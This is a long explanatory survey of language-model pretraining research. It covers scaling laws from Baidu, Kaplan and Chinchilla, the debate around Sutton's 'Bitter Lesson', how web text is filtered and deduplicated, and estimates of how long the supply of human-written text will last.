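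The effects of data, compute and model size are harder to separate, because all three rose together between GPT-2 and GPT-3 while the architecture stayed nearly the same. The eight GPT-3 models all processed the same number of tokens from the same mixture, so their improvement came from size and the compute that size requires. More tokens can't explain GPT-3's lead over other models either, because T5 had processed about three times as many and RoBERTa more than six times as many. But GPT-3's mixture was larger and more varied than earlier corpora. Brown and colleagues did not train a model of the same size on WebText alone, so their results don't show how much of GPT-3's ability came from the wider range of text.

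## Scaling laws and the argument for computing power, 2017–2022

### How much more data is worth

By 2017, researchers knew that more data and larger networks usually helped, but they could rarely predict by how much. To measure this, Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained leading networks for language modeling, translation, speech recognition and image classification on portions of a dataset, each about twice the size of the last. For each portion, they searched for the network size that gave the best results on held-out examples, because a network with too few parameters would have hidden the benefit of extra data. The experiments used about 50 years of GPU time.

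In all four fields, the error followed a power law over a wide range:

ε(m) = α × m^β.

Here m is the amount of training data, ε is the error, α sets the height of the curve and β, a negative number, sets its slope. Under a power law, every doubling of the data cuts the error by the same percentage. The last two columns of the table follow from the exponents.

| Task | Measure | β | Reduction per doubling of data | Data needed to halve the measure |
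|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | Wrong labels | −0.309 | 19% | 9 times as much |
| Speech recognition | Wrong characters | −0.299 | 19% | 10 times |
| Translation | Wrong tokens | −0.128 | 8.5% | 225 times |
| Language modeling, by character | Loss | −0.0936 | 6.3% | 1,600 times |
| Language modeling, by word | Loss | −0.0656 | 4.4% | 39,000 times |

Error rates and losses aren't directly comparable, but language models needed much more text for a modest gain. Statistical theory had predicted exponents of −0.5 or −1, and nobody could explain why the measured exponents were so much smaller. The curves must also flatten eventually, since no model can predict text perfectly.

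Better methods lowered the curves but hardly changed their slopes. Two-layer LSTMs, four-layer LSTMs and recurrent highway networks had word-level exponents within about 1 percent of each other. Switching to the Adam optimizer lowered the loss of the character models by about 5 percent at every dataset size but barely changed the exponent. Two quite different speech recognition networks also had the same exponent.

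Loss falls very slowly as training data grows, so a method that lowers it even slightly is worth a lot of data. At the scaling exponent for word-level language models, a method that lowers the loss by 10 percent achieves as much as training on five times the text.

If the curves of competing methods are parallel, researchers can compare the methods on small datasets and expect the ranking to hold on large ones, as Hestness and colleagues at Baidu suggested. In 2001, however, Banko and Brill had found that one of the best learners at a million words became the worst at a billion. The Baidu evidence on language models also covered only recurrent networks.

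### "The Bitter Lesson"

In March 2019, Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, drew a much broader conclusion from the history of AI. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argued roughly as follows:

1. The cost of computation falls exponentially.
2. Researchers tend to plan as though the available computation were fixed. On that assumption, building in human knowledge of the problem is one of the few ways to improve a system, and it usually works at first.
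3. Over a period slightly longer than a typical project, far more computation becomes available. Systems that depend on built-in knowledge stall, while general methods based on search and learning go on improving.
4. Researchers should therefore build in only general methods for discovering structure, and leave out the structure they think they have already found.

Sutton's examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Language processing fits the third step well. Statistical methods replaced hand-written translation rules, and the large gains that researchers in 2000 had expected from linguistics came from neural networks with almost no built-in grammar.

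A doubling every two years would have multiplied computing power by eight between 2012 and 2018, but the computing power used in the largest AI experiments grew 300,000-fold. The rest of the growth depended mainly on higher spending, which can't keep rising at that rate indefinitely.

The argument for computing power also leaves out data. IBM's system could not have learned to translate French without the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, however much computation it used. The rules that cleaned the C4 corpus are a form of human knowledge too, because they reflect judgments about which web pages are worth reading.

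The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019), objecting that the successful systems contain a great deal of human design. Engineers designed image recognition networks, for example, to apply the same parameters at every position in a picture, because an object can appear anywhere. A network that had to learn this would need far more computation. Brooks added that most problems still required a person to design a suitable network, and that chips were no longer improving as fast as before. *The Wrong Classroom* (Bailey, 2019) summarized his point as a denial that these successes were ever "pure search and learning".

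One pretrained Transformer can do most language tasks, so the need for a separate network for each problem has largely disappeared. The argument that progress depends on human design holds up better. People had to invent the LSTM's gates, dropout and attention, and each made extra computation more useful.

General methods are ideas too, but this doesn't refute Sutton. His essay claims that the designs that succeed in the long run are those that can use more computation. A common reading, as in TechTalks' *The real “Bitter Lesson” of artificial intelligence* (2022), is that he credits progress to cheaper computation instead of human design. The Transformer is a good example of a design that can use more computation. Recurrent networks were just as general but made much poorer use of GPUs, which shows how much can depend on finding such a design.

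Max Welling, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, replied in the 2019 essay "Do we still need models or just more data and compute?" that the answer depends on how much data there is. With plenty of examples, a network does better without human assumptions, but with few examples it needs them to make up for the missing data. Kneser–Ney smoothing fit this pattern, since its advantage shrank as the amount of training text grew.

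Sutton has since questioned whether language models fit the bitter lesson. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said that they use massive computation but are also a way of putting in a lot of human knowledge. They may therefore run into the limits of the available text. Sutton expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another case of the bitter lesson.

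In the original essay, Sutton warned against knowledge that researchers write into a system by hand. A language model extracts its knowledge from text by a general method that improves with more computation, so it fits the lesson as he first stated it. But the argument for computing power has a real weakness, which was raised in the 2025 objection. If a method learns from what people have written, more computation helps only as long as there is enough good text to train on.

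### Formulas for parameters, data and compute

A year after Sutton's essay, OpenAI researchers gave the argument for scale a numerical form. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, for how the loss falls as parameters, data or compute grow. Kaplan and colleagues trained Transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on as many as 23 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit. They fitted a separate power law for each resource, assuming the others were plentiful:

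L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076,

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 and

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050.

Doubling the number of parameters (N) lowers the loss by about 5 percent, doubling the number of tokens (D) by 6 percent, and doubling the compute (C) by 3 percent if the developer divides it well. Compute is measured in petaflop/s-days, each equal to 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations, and its trend held over eight powers of ten.

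The most influential result concerned how to divide a compute budget. A larger model learns more from each token, so it reaches a given loss after fewer training steps, though each step costs more. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best plan was to train a very large model and stop well before it had learned all it could, when its loss was still about 10 percent above its eventual level. They estimated that a developer following this plan would need 65 percent less compute than one who trained a smaller model almost to the end. The best size and amount of text grew as

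N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) concluded that "big models may be more important than big data". By its estimates, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times as large and train it on only 1.9 times as much text.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) found that the details of the architecture mattered little. For a fixed number of parameters, a Transformer could be deep and narrow or shallow and wide with similar results. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with GPT-2's 48 narrower layers. But loss falls so slowly with compute that, by the paper's formula, making up a 3 percent difference would take about 80 percent more compute.

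The choice between a Transformer and an LSTM made a larger difference. The two predicted tokens near the beginning of a passage equally well, but the LSTMs did worse on later tokens, where a model benefits from using a long stretch of earlier text. The finding that architecture had a weak effect therefore applied to variations on the Transformer.

Kaplan and colleagues noticed a contradiction in their own results. If developers increased data as slowly as the advice implied, the loss predicted from compute would eventually fall below the lowest loss achievable with so little text. At least one of the formulas had to fail by then. They estimated that this would happen at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, with an uncertainty of a factor of ten either way. Their estimate equals 8.6 × 10²³ operations, less than three times the compute OpenAI used for GPT-3 a few months later.

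### Chinchilla: a smaller model and more text

Over the next two years, developers mostly made models larger and kept the amount of text about the same. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, then reconsidered how to divide the budget. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best division in three ways:

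1. They trained models of fixed sizes for four different lengths of time each. For every amount of compute, they then noted which model had reached the lowest loss.
2. They fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes with each. A model that was too small lacked parameters, and one that was too large saw too little text, so the losses for each budget formed a valley. The bottom of the valley gave the best size.
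3. They fitted a single formula for the loss to all the results.

The three methods gave exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 for model size, and 0.50, 0.51 and 0.54 for data, so as compute increases, parameters and text should grow at about the same rate. With ten times the compute, each should be about 3.2 times as large.

The fitted formula was

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28.

The first term is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and infinite training text, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. The second is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by having limited training text.

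DeepMind's largest model at the time was Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens of training. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their result by training a new model, Chinchilla, with about the same compute but 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives these losses:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable loss | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Penalty for limited size | 0.05 | 0.08 |
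| Penalty for limited text | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Total | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Limited training text added almost five times as much to Gopher's loss as limited model size did. Cutting the model to a quarter of its size raised the loss by 0.03, and training it on more text lowered the loss by 0.09.

On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6 percent correctly, compared with 60.0 percent for Gopher and 43.9 percent for GPT-3. Chinchilla's score was also higher than the 63.4 percent that forecasters had expected the best model to reach in June 2023. On 62 tasks from a collection called BIG-bench, Chinchilla averaged 65.1 percent and Gopher 54.4 percent. Chinchilla also beat a model with 530 billion parameters on most tests, and was much cheaper to run because it was smaller.

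The comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effects of model size and amount of training text, because DeepMind also trained Chinchilla with a better optimizer, a slightly different vocabulary and a slightly different mixture of text. Chinchilla's training text was also more than four times as large, and more likely to include some test passages, so Hoffmann and colleagues gave less weight to the tests of predicting text. A smaller experiment supports the main result. When both were trained with 10²¹ operations, a model of 2.8 billion parameters beat one of 4.7 billion, roughly the size that Kaplan's formula recommended.

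The large models of the time were far from the new optimum, as their numbers of tokens per parameter show.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (billions) | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 137 | 168 | 1.2 |
| GPT-3 | 175 | 300 | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | 178 | 300 | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 | 300 | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 | 270 | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 | 1,400 | 20 |

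Hoffmann and colleagues estimated, using the first of their three methods, that a model of GPT-3's size needed 3.7 trillion training tokens and a trillion-parameter model needed 21 trillion. They concluded that developers needed larger datasets, but expected these to help only if the text was of high quality. This made data as important as model size in planning a training run and raised the question of how long the supply of human-written text would last.

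Chinchilla's improvement came from using fewer parameters and more training text, and owed almost nothing to extra compute. This counts as a change of method, but it was possible only because DeepMind had another 1.1 trillion tokens to use. Later researchers converted the gain from such a change into an equivalent amount of compute.

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but it does not account for the cost of using the model afterward. A developer who expects many users may prefer a smaller model trained for longer. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 1,875 tokens per parameter.

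### Why the first estimate was wrong

Kaplan and colleagues had studied the same kind of network as Hoffmann and colleagues but given conflicting advice. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning rate, which sets how far each training step shifts the parameters, explained the disagreement. Developers usually reduce this rate gradually during training. Kaplan and colleagues had reduced it on the same long schedule for every model, so short runs ended before the rate had fallen much, and those models scored worse than they could have.

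In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation with more than 900 training runs. They reproduced Kaplan's setup and then corrected it step by step. The table shows how the exponent for model size changed when they used text from Common Crawl.

| Setup | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's setup | 0.835 |
| Counting the computation in the last layer | 0.706 |
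| Also shortening the warmup for small models | 0.602 |
| Also matching the learning rate schedule to each run | 0.571 |
| Tuning the optimizer for each size instead, with no such schedule | 0.497 |

The last layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary, accounts for about 10 percent of the computation in the larger models but up to about 90 percent in the smallest, so leaving it out makes small models appear to need much less computation than they do. Kaplan's warmup, an initial period in which the learning rate rises from zero, lasted for about 1.6 billion tokens, more than the best total amount of training text for many small models. These models therefore had to train on too much text, which made the amount of text needed appear to grow only slowly with compute. Small models also updated their parameters too few times, because each update used half a million tokens. The learning-rate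 schedule that Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed made little difference to the exponent.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion mostly by calculation. Kaplan and colleagues had left word vectors out of their parameter counts because the trends looked cleaner without them. Word vectors make up half the total in a model with about 10 million other parameters, but only a tiny share in a very large model. The counted part therefore grows faster than the whole model, which exaggerates how fast the best model size grows with computing power. When Pearce and Song applied Kaplan's way of counting to Chinchilla's formula, for models of the sizes Kaplan had studied, they got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, close to Kaplan's published 0.73.

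Most of the disagreement came from small models, where these choices distort the results most. Developers had relied on a trend from models with at most 1.5 billion parameters to plan models more than a hundred times larger. Such an error can waste little compute at first. Kaplan estimated that a model 2.2 times too large wastes only about 20 percent of it. But if the exponent is too high, the recommended size moves further from the optimum as the compute budget grows.

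Chinchilla's formula had errors of its own. It implies that the best ratio is about 70 tokens per parameter, which conflicts with the other two methods and with the 20 that DeepMind used. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results from a published graph by reading the positions and colors of its points, and fitted the formula again:

L = 1.82 + 482.0 / N^0.348 + 2085.4 / D^0.366.

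DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early because of a badly chosen setting, and rounding the exponents in the published formula had made the fit worse. The corrected formula gives an optimum of about 20 tokens per parameter. It predicts a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, about half the advantage predicted before. Chinchilla's penalties for limited size and limited text are now almost equal, at 0.08 each, while Gopher's are 0.05 and 0.13. The correction therefore strengthens the conclusion about balancing model size and text.

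The estimate of the unavoidable loss also rose, from 1.69 to 1.82. This floor matters for forecasts because only the loss above it can fall. Under the corrected formula, each doubling of compute removes about 12 percent of the loss above the floor.

The best ratio of tokens to parameters can change with the training recipe or the kind of text, because a scaling law describes only one combination of the two. Besiroglu and colleagues, for example, cite work by the Chinese developer DeepSeek in which the best ratio was lower for better text.

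### Do better architectures keep their advantage?

Researchers had proposed many changes to the Transformer, but the best-known models used few of them. To find out why, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, reimplemented more than 40 of these changes at Google. They pretrained each version on C4 with the same settings, kept either its size or its computation close to that of a standard 223-million-parameter Transformer, and tested it on language understanding, summarization, question answering and translation.

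Most of the changes didn't help. Some small ones did and later became common, such as a simpler way of rescaling the numbers between layers, and "gated" layers that multiply two versions of their input together. Other successful changes made the network slower or gave it many more parameters, as in mixture-of-experts networks, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Several of the successful changes were first developed in the same software that Narang and colleagues used, which suggests that some published gains depend on details of the programming.

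Narang and colleagues deliberately used the same training settings for every version. A change that works only after careful tuning is less useful in practice, but fixed settings may also favor the standard Transformer, because earlier researchers had chosen them for it. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom had shown with the LSTM how much tuning can alter a ranking. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) nevertheless reports the same result as Narang and colleagues for 20 changes proposed after 2021, tested in models with 1.2 billion parameters.

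In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained ten architectures at a range of sizes. These included standard Transformers, mixture-of-experts networks and designs that replace attention with other operations. The architectures improved at different rates as they grew, and the best one at one size wasn't always the best at another, so a comparison made at only one or two sizes may not hold at others.

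This contradicts the parallel curves of 2017, at least as a general rule. Hestness and colleagues compared fairly similar recurrent networks, while Tay and colleagues covered a much wider range of architectures. If two curves have different slopes, a small experiment can lead a developer to choose the wrong architecture, and the value of choosing the right one depends on how much compute the developer has.

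## Better filtering and the limited supply of human text, 2020–2026

By Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 500 billion parameters needs about 10 trillion tokens of text, more than 30 times what GPT-3 had processed. Only the web could supply that much, so developers put more and more work into choosing which pages to use.

### Hand-picked sources or the web alone

At first, many researchers believed that web pages alone would make a second-rate corpus. *The Pile* (2021) describes a collection of 22 sources, including books, technical articles and online conversations, in which pages from Common Crawl make up only 18 percent. Models of about GPT-2's size did better on many kinds of text when trained on The Pile than when trained on raw Common Crawl.

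Hand-picked sources take a lot of work because each needs its own processing and yields limited text. Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, tried to do without them. They extracted about five trillion tokens of English from Common Crawl, leaving out Wikipedia and other well-known good sources. Their models, with up to 7.5 billion parameters, outperformed public models trained on The Pile with a similar amount of compute. Web text had looked inferior to hand-picked sources largely because earlier pipelines had cleaned it less thoroughly.

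### How a web page becomes training text

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, tested such a pipeline step by step at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. They trained more than 70 models. Within each experiment, the models had the same design and amount of training and differed only in their text. The resulting corpus, FineWeb, contains 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. Pipelines vary in order and detail, but most now include these steps:

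1. A program extracts the main text from a page's HTML code and drops menus, footers and advertisements. Common Crawl's ready-made plain text retains much of this clutter, and models trained on it did clearly worse.
2. A small classifier identifies the language from short sequences of letters. After this step, RefinedWeb retained 48 percent of the original documents.
3. Rules remove pages from blocked sites, pages that repeat the same lines, and pages with too many symbols or an unusual length. RefinedWeb was down to 23 percent.
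4. Another program removes copies and near-copies, which brought RefinedWeb to little more than a tenth of the crawl.
5. A classifier scores the remaining pages for quality, and the developer keeps the best. The RefinedWeb team skipped this step because it feared adding biases.
6. The developer mixes the web text with code, scientific papers and other sources, and decides how often to use each.

Near-copies are hard to find, because nobody can compare every pair among billions of pages. The usual method, MinHash, gives each page a short fingerprint. A hash function turns every five-word sequence on the page into a number, and the program keeps the smallest. Two pages get the same smallest number with probability s, the share of their distinct five-word sequences that they have in common. The FineWeb pipeline repeats this with 112 different functions, sorts the results into 14 groups of 8,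 and treats two pages as copies if all the numbers in any one group match. The probability of a match is

1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴.

In FineWeb's deduplication, the chance that two pages are flagged as duplicates is about 5 percent if they share half their word sequences, 77 percent if they share three quarters, and nearly 100 percent if they share nine tenths.

Removing more copies did not always help. When the team removed copies across all 96 snapshots, working from the newest to the oldest, 4 trillion tokens remained, and models trained on them did hardly better than models trained on text with all the copies left in. In a snapshot from 2013, this process kept about a tenth of the text, and a model trained on that tenth did worse than one trained on the text that had been removed. The pages it kept contained more advertisements and lists of keywords. Removing copies only within each snapshot left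 20 trillion tokens and gave much better models. The team suspected that most of the benefit comes from removing pages with hundreds of thousands of copies.

Finally, the team used a classifier to pick out the most educational 1.3 trillion tokens. Models trained on this subset, FineWeb-Edu, did far better on tests of knowledge and reasoning such as MMLU.

### DataComp-LM: one recipe, many corpora

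Comparisons between corpora had usually been unreliable, because teams also differed in architecture, compute and tuning. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) held these constant at each of five scales, so that only the data varied. It supplied a set training recipe for each scale and a pool of 240 trillion tokens containing all the text of Common Crawl before 2023. The smallest scale uses a model with 412 million parameters and 8.2 billion tokens, and the largest uses a model with 6.9 billion parameters and 276 billion tokens, which takes about 600 times as much compute. Participants choose the training text, train a model on it and evaluate the model on 53 tests.

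Li and colleagues ran 416 experiments. They compared ways of selecting pages by training models of 1.4 billion parameters on text that had already passed RefinedWeb's rules. Each model's score is its average over 22 tests, rescaled so that guessing gives 0 and perfect answers give 100.

| Selection method | Score |
|---|---|
| RefinedWeb's rules only | 27.5 |
| Pages that many other pages link to | 26.1 |
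| Removing pages with similar content | 27.1 |
| Classifier using a neural network's text vectors | 27.2 |
| Asking a language model whether the page is useful | 28.6 |
| Pages with low perplexity under a small language model | 29.0 |
| Pages whose words a small model finds reasonable | 29.2 |
| fastText classifier | 30.2 |

The simplest classifier, fastText, performed best. It uses only single words and pairs of neighboring words, and learns which of them distinguish good examples from ordinary web pages. Its success depended on the choice of good examples. Li and colleagues used OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions with answers, and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The good examples for GPT-3 had been Wikipedia, books and pages linked on Reddit. The next table shows results for models with 6.9 billion parameters.

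| Good examples | Share of pages kept | Score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and explanations | 10% | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| Instructions and explanations | 15% | 39.8 | 27.2 |
| Instructions and explanations | 20% | 38.7 | 24.2 |
| Mixture like GPT-3's | 10% | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| Pages linked on Reddit | 10% | 34.7 | 25.0 |

Part of this gain may come from choosing text that suits the tests rather than text that is better in general, since the tests consist mostly of questions and the classifier favors text that resembles answers. GPT-4 wrote most of OpenHermes, so the filter also depends partly on the output of a much larger model. Copies of the test questions in the training data don't seem to explain the gain, because removing pages that overlapped with MMLU did not lower the score.

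The experiments also showed that adding curated sources to web text, as The Pile did, does not always improve a model. Replacing a third of the training text with Wikipedia, books, papers and code raised a model's score from 23.7 to 25.9 when the rest came from C4, but lowered it from 31.1 to 29.9 when the rest came from the new corpus.

A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2.6 trillion tokens, most of them from the new corpus, reached 63.7 percent on MMLU. Meta's Llama 3 8B reached 66.2 percent with 6.6 times as much compute. That ratio overstates the effect of filtering, because Meta trained Llama 3 8B far beyond the point of lowest loss for its compute, and the model was better at code and mathematics. The comparison with FineWeb-Edu is fairer, because Li and colleagues trained both models themselves. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 140 billion tokens of their corpus scored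 44.1 on the main measure and 38.3 on MMLU. A model of the same size trained on twice as many tokens of FineWeb-Edu scored 41.9 and 37.3. Better selection therefore more than made up for using half the compute, even against a corpus that was already heavily filtered.

The ranking of ten corpora at smaller scales predicted their ranking at 6.9 billion parameters well, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.98. This was encouraging, since the ranking of architectures can change with scale. But the pools of text grew along with the models, so even strict filters left enough to avoid much repetition, and the experiments didn't test what happens when good text runs out.

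### Filtering and mixing in 2025 and 2026

Later pipelines improved on these filters. *Ultra-FineWeb* (2025) describes a way to train and check classifiers using less computing power. These classifiers selected about a trillion English tokens from FineWeb, and small models trained on those tokens outperformed models trained on FineWeb-Edu.

The developer Reflection describes its corpus in unusual detail in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It started with 245 billion web pages and had 97 billion left after removing exact copies. The table shows the amount of English and technical text from that point on, in trillions of tokens.

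| Kind of page | Before filtering | Near-copies removed | After rules | After classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General English | 100.8 | 47.0 | 14.9 | 6.7 |
| Science and engineering | 6.9 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| Code | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Mathematics | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Total | 111.0 | 52.7 | 19.5 | 9.7 |

Reflection sorted pages by subject before applying rules, because rules written for prose misclassify formulas and code as garbage. A widely used set of rules would have removed 80 to 88 percent of the technical web text in the final corpus. For general English pages, Reflection trained a classifier on several hundred thousand judgments by a strong language model. In experiments at several sizes, this classifier had an average compute-equivalent gain of 1.35 over the DataComp-LM classifier. Using the better pages more often than the others added about 10 percent.

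Developers have also become more systematic about mixing training data. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how the open project Marin combined 152 public datasets. The team sorted the text into 40 topics and five levels of quality, trained more than 1,000 small models on different mixtures of the resulting 200 groups, and fitted a formula that predicts test scores from the mixture.

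*Repetition Mismatch* (2026) explains that small experiments can mislead here because they repeat limited data less often than the full run does. Suppose a mathematics collection of 10 billion tokens makes up a tenth of the mixture. A test run of 20 billion tokens uses a fifth of the collection once, but a full run of 10 trillion tokens goes through all of it 100 times. Reflection avoided this by shrinking each dataset in its small experiments, so that text was repeated about as often as in the final run.

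### How much text people have written

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated the total supply of human text in *Will we run out of data?* (2022, revised 2024). In the revised version, they used Google's index as a measure of the searchable web and put it at about 250 billion pages. At some 7,000 bytes of text per page and four bytes per token, that is roughly 440 trillion tokens. Once they allowed for the uncertainty in each number, their median estimate was 510 trillion.

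| Source | Tokens (trillions) | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 | 100–260 |
| Searchable web | 510 | 130–2,100 |
| Whole web, including closed platforms | 3,100 | 1,900–5,200 |

Villalobos and colleagues assumed that only 10 to 40 percent of web text is good enough to use once copies are removed, and that repeating it can multiply the effective supply by three to five. Reflection's filters kept 18 percent of the text left after it removed near-copies, which fits the first assumption. The two adjustments roughly cancel out, leaving an effective supply of about 400 trillion tokens.

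Training sets had been growing 2.4-fold a year, and the largest in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens. If this growth continued, they would match the supply of human text between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028. Developers who train small models for a long time would reach that limit about a year earlier. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate from the 2022 version that high-quality English text would run out by 2024. By the time of the revision, RefinedWeb had shown that filtered web pages could replace much of the text that people had counted as high quality.

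Using text from closed platforms and private messages would postpone the date when developers run out of public human text by only about a year and a half, and it would violate users' privacy. Paying people to write more would cost too much, since ten million people typing all day would produce 70 trillion words a year and earn hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Developers do pay experts for small amounts of specialized material, mostly for post-training.

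### Closed sites and "peak data"

Some of the existing supply is also becoming harder to use. Site owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Longpre, Mahari and colleagues examined 14,000 web domains that common training corpora draw on. Between 2023 and 2024, robots.txt files newly restricted about 5 percent of the tokens in C4, and at least 28 percent of those from its most actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45 percent of C4. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default on new sites.

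Crawlers can technically ignore the requests in robots.txt, and the requests don't remove text from copies made earlier, such as DataComp-LM's pool, which contains only pages from before 2023. The requests matter more for recent information and for developers who choose to respect them. Held notes that Marin's corpus shrinks slightly whenever programmers withdraw their code from a public collection it uses, so nobody can reproduce the corpus exactly.

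In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left the company, told the NeurIPS conference that the field had reached "peak data". He argued that computing power kept growing but there was only one internet to train on, so pretraining as researchers knew it would end.

Pretraining continued, but among developers who publish their figures, the supply of new human text stopped growing at its old pace. Had training sets kept growing 2.4-fold a year from 10 trillion tokens, they would have reached nearly 60 trillion by 2026. Held reports that recent open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, train on 15 to 40 trillion. Even these figures can include repeated text. Reflection trained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, but only 13.7 trillion of them were distinct, fewer than Meta had used for Llama 3.1 in 2024. Leading closed developers rarely publish such numbers,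 so they may have followed the old trend for longer.

### What repeated text is worth

Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, to measure how quickly repeated text loses its value. They adapted Chinchilla's formula by replacing the number of tokens D with an effective number D′:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)).

Here U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and R* is a constant that they estimated at about 15. The formula gives these values:

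| Passes through the text | Worth as much as this many times the text, all new |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 14.9 |
| Unlimited | 16 |

Training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on new text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that went through 44 billion tokens four times had a loss only 0.5 percent higher than one that saw 178 billion different tokens. Beyond about 16 passes, further repetition adds very little. Python code could also replace about half the English text without lowering scores on ordinary language tasks.

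Better methods can get more out of the same text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues studied how well a model could do with 200 million tokens and unlimited computing power. They found that the best weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small and so discourages memorization, was about 30 times the usual value. They estimated that by also combining several separately trained models, they could match their baseline with about a fifth of the data. These methods use extra compute to make up for limited text, which is useful when compute is growing faster than the supply of text.

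*Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026), however, reports that mixture-of-experts networks, the design used in Beam and many other recent models, memorize repeated text sooner than standard networks do. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that the right number of passes is higher for text that models can predict well, and slightly higher for larger models.

### Does filtering still help with enough compute?

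After strict filtering, a developer must choose between repeating a small amount of good text and using more text of lower quality. By Chinchilla's ratio, DataComp-LM's final corpus of 3.8 trillion tokens is too small for a model with a trillion parameters. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested whether filtering is necessary when compute is plentiful.

Researchers drew a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions of it. The loosest filter kept 50 percent of the tokens, RefinedWeb's rules kept 13 percent, and DataComp-LM's full pipeline kept 2.1 percent. They then trained models of many sizes on the unfiltered sample and on each filtered version until further training stopped helping, and measured the loss on two cleaned web corpora and one collection of synthetic text. The unfiltered sample gave the worst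 results when compute was limited, but it eventually beat all five filtered versions in models with 330 million parameters or more.

Even deliberately bad text did little lasting harm. Mohri and colleagues shuffled the words in each of a set of additional web pages and added these pages to the sample. A model with 15 million parameters got worse, but one with 330 million got better after enough training, unless the shuffled pages outnumbered the normal ones eight to one. The shuffled pages still show which words occur together, and a large enough model seems able to distinguish them from normal prose.

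The result offers little guidance on which filters developers should use today. In the sample, DataComp-LM's pipeline left only about 14 million tokens, so models had to repeat them an enormous number of times. Larger samples also needed more compute before unfiltered text gave better results than filtered text. For a model with a billion parameters, training on unfiltered text overtook training on text filtered by RefinedWeb's rules after about one pass through 670 million tokens, three passes through 2 billion and ten through 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues extrapolated this trend to estimate that training on the whole 240-trillion-token pool would overtake training on the filtered text at around 10³⁰ operations. That is about 2,000 times the largest training run they cite, and the estimate is based on models with at most 7 billion parameters. They studied only standard networks without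 synthetic data, and expect filtering to remain important whenever compute is limited.

The best filter becomes looser as compute grows. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* reports that training on distinct unfiltered text worked better than repeating strictly filtered text many times, but that a filter of medium strictness was probably better than either. Reflection sorted its English web text by quality into 20 equal groups. Keeping the top three groups worked best in its smallest experiments, and keeping the top six worked best in its largest. Beam's full training run was larger still, so Reflection kept the top nine.

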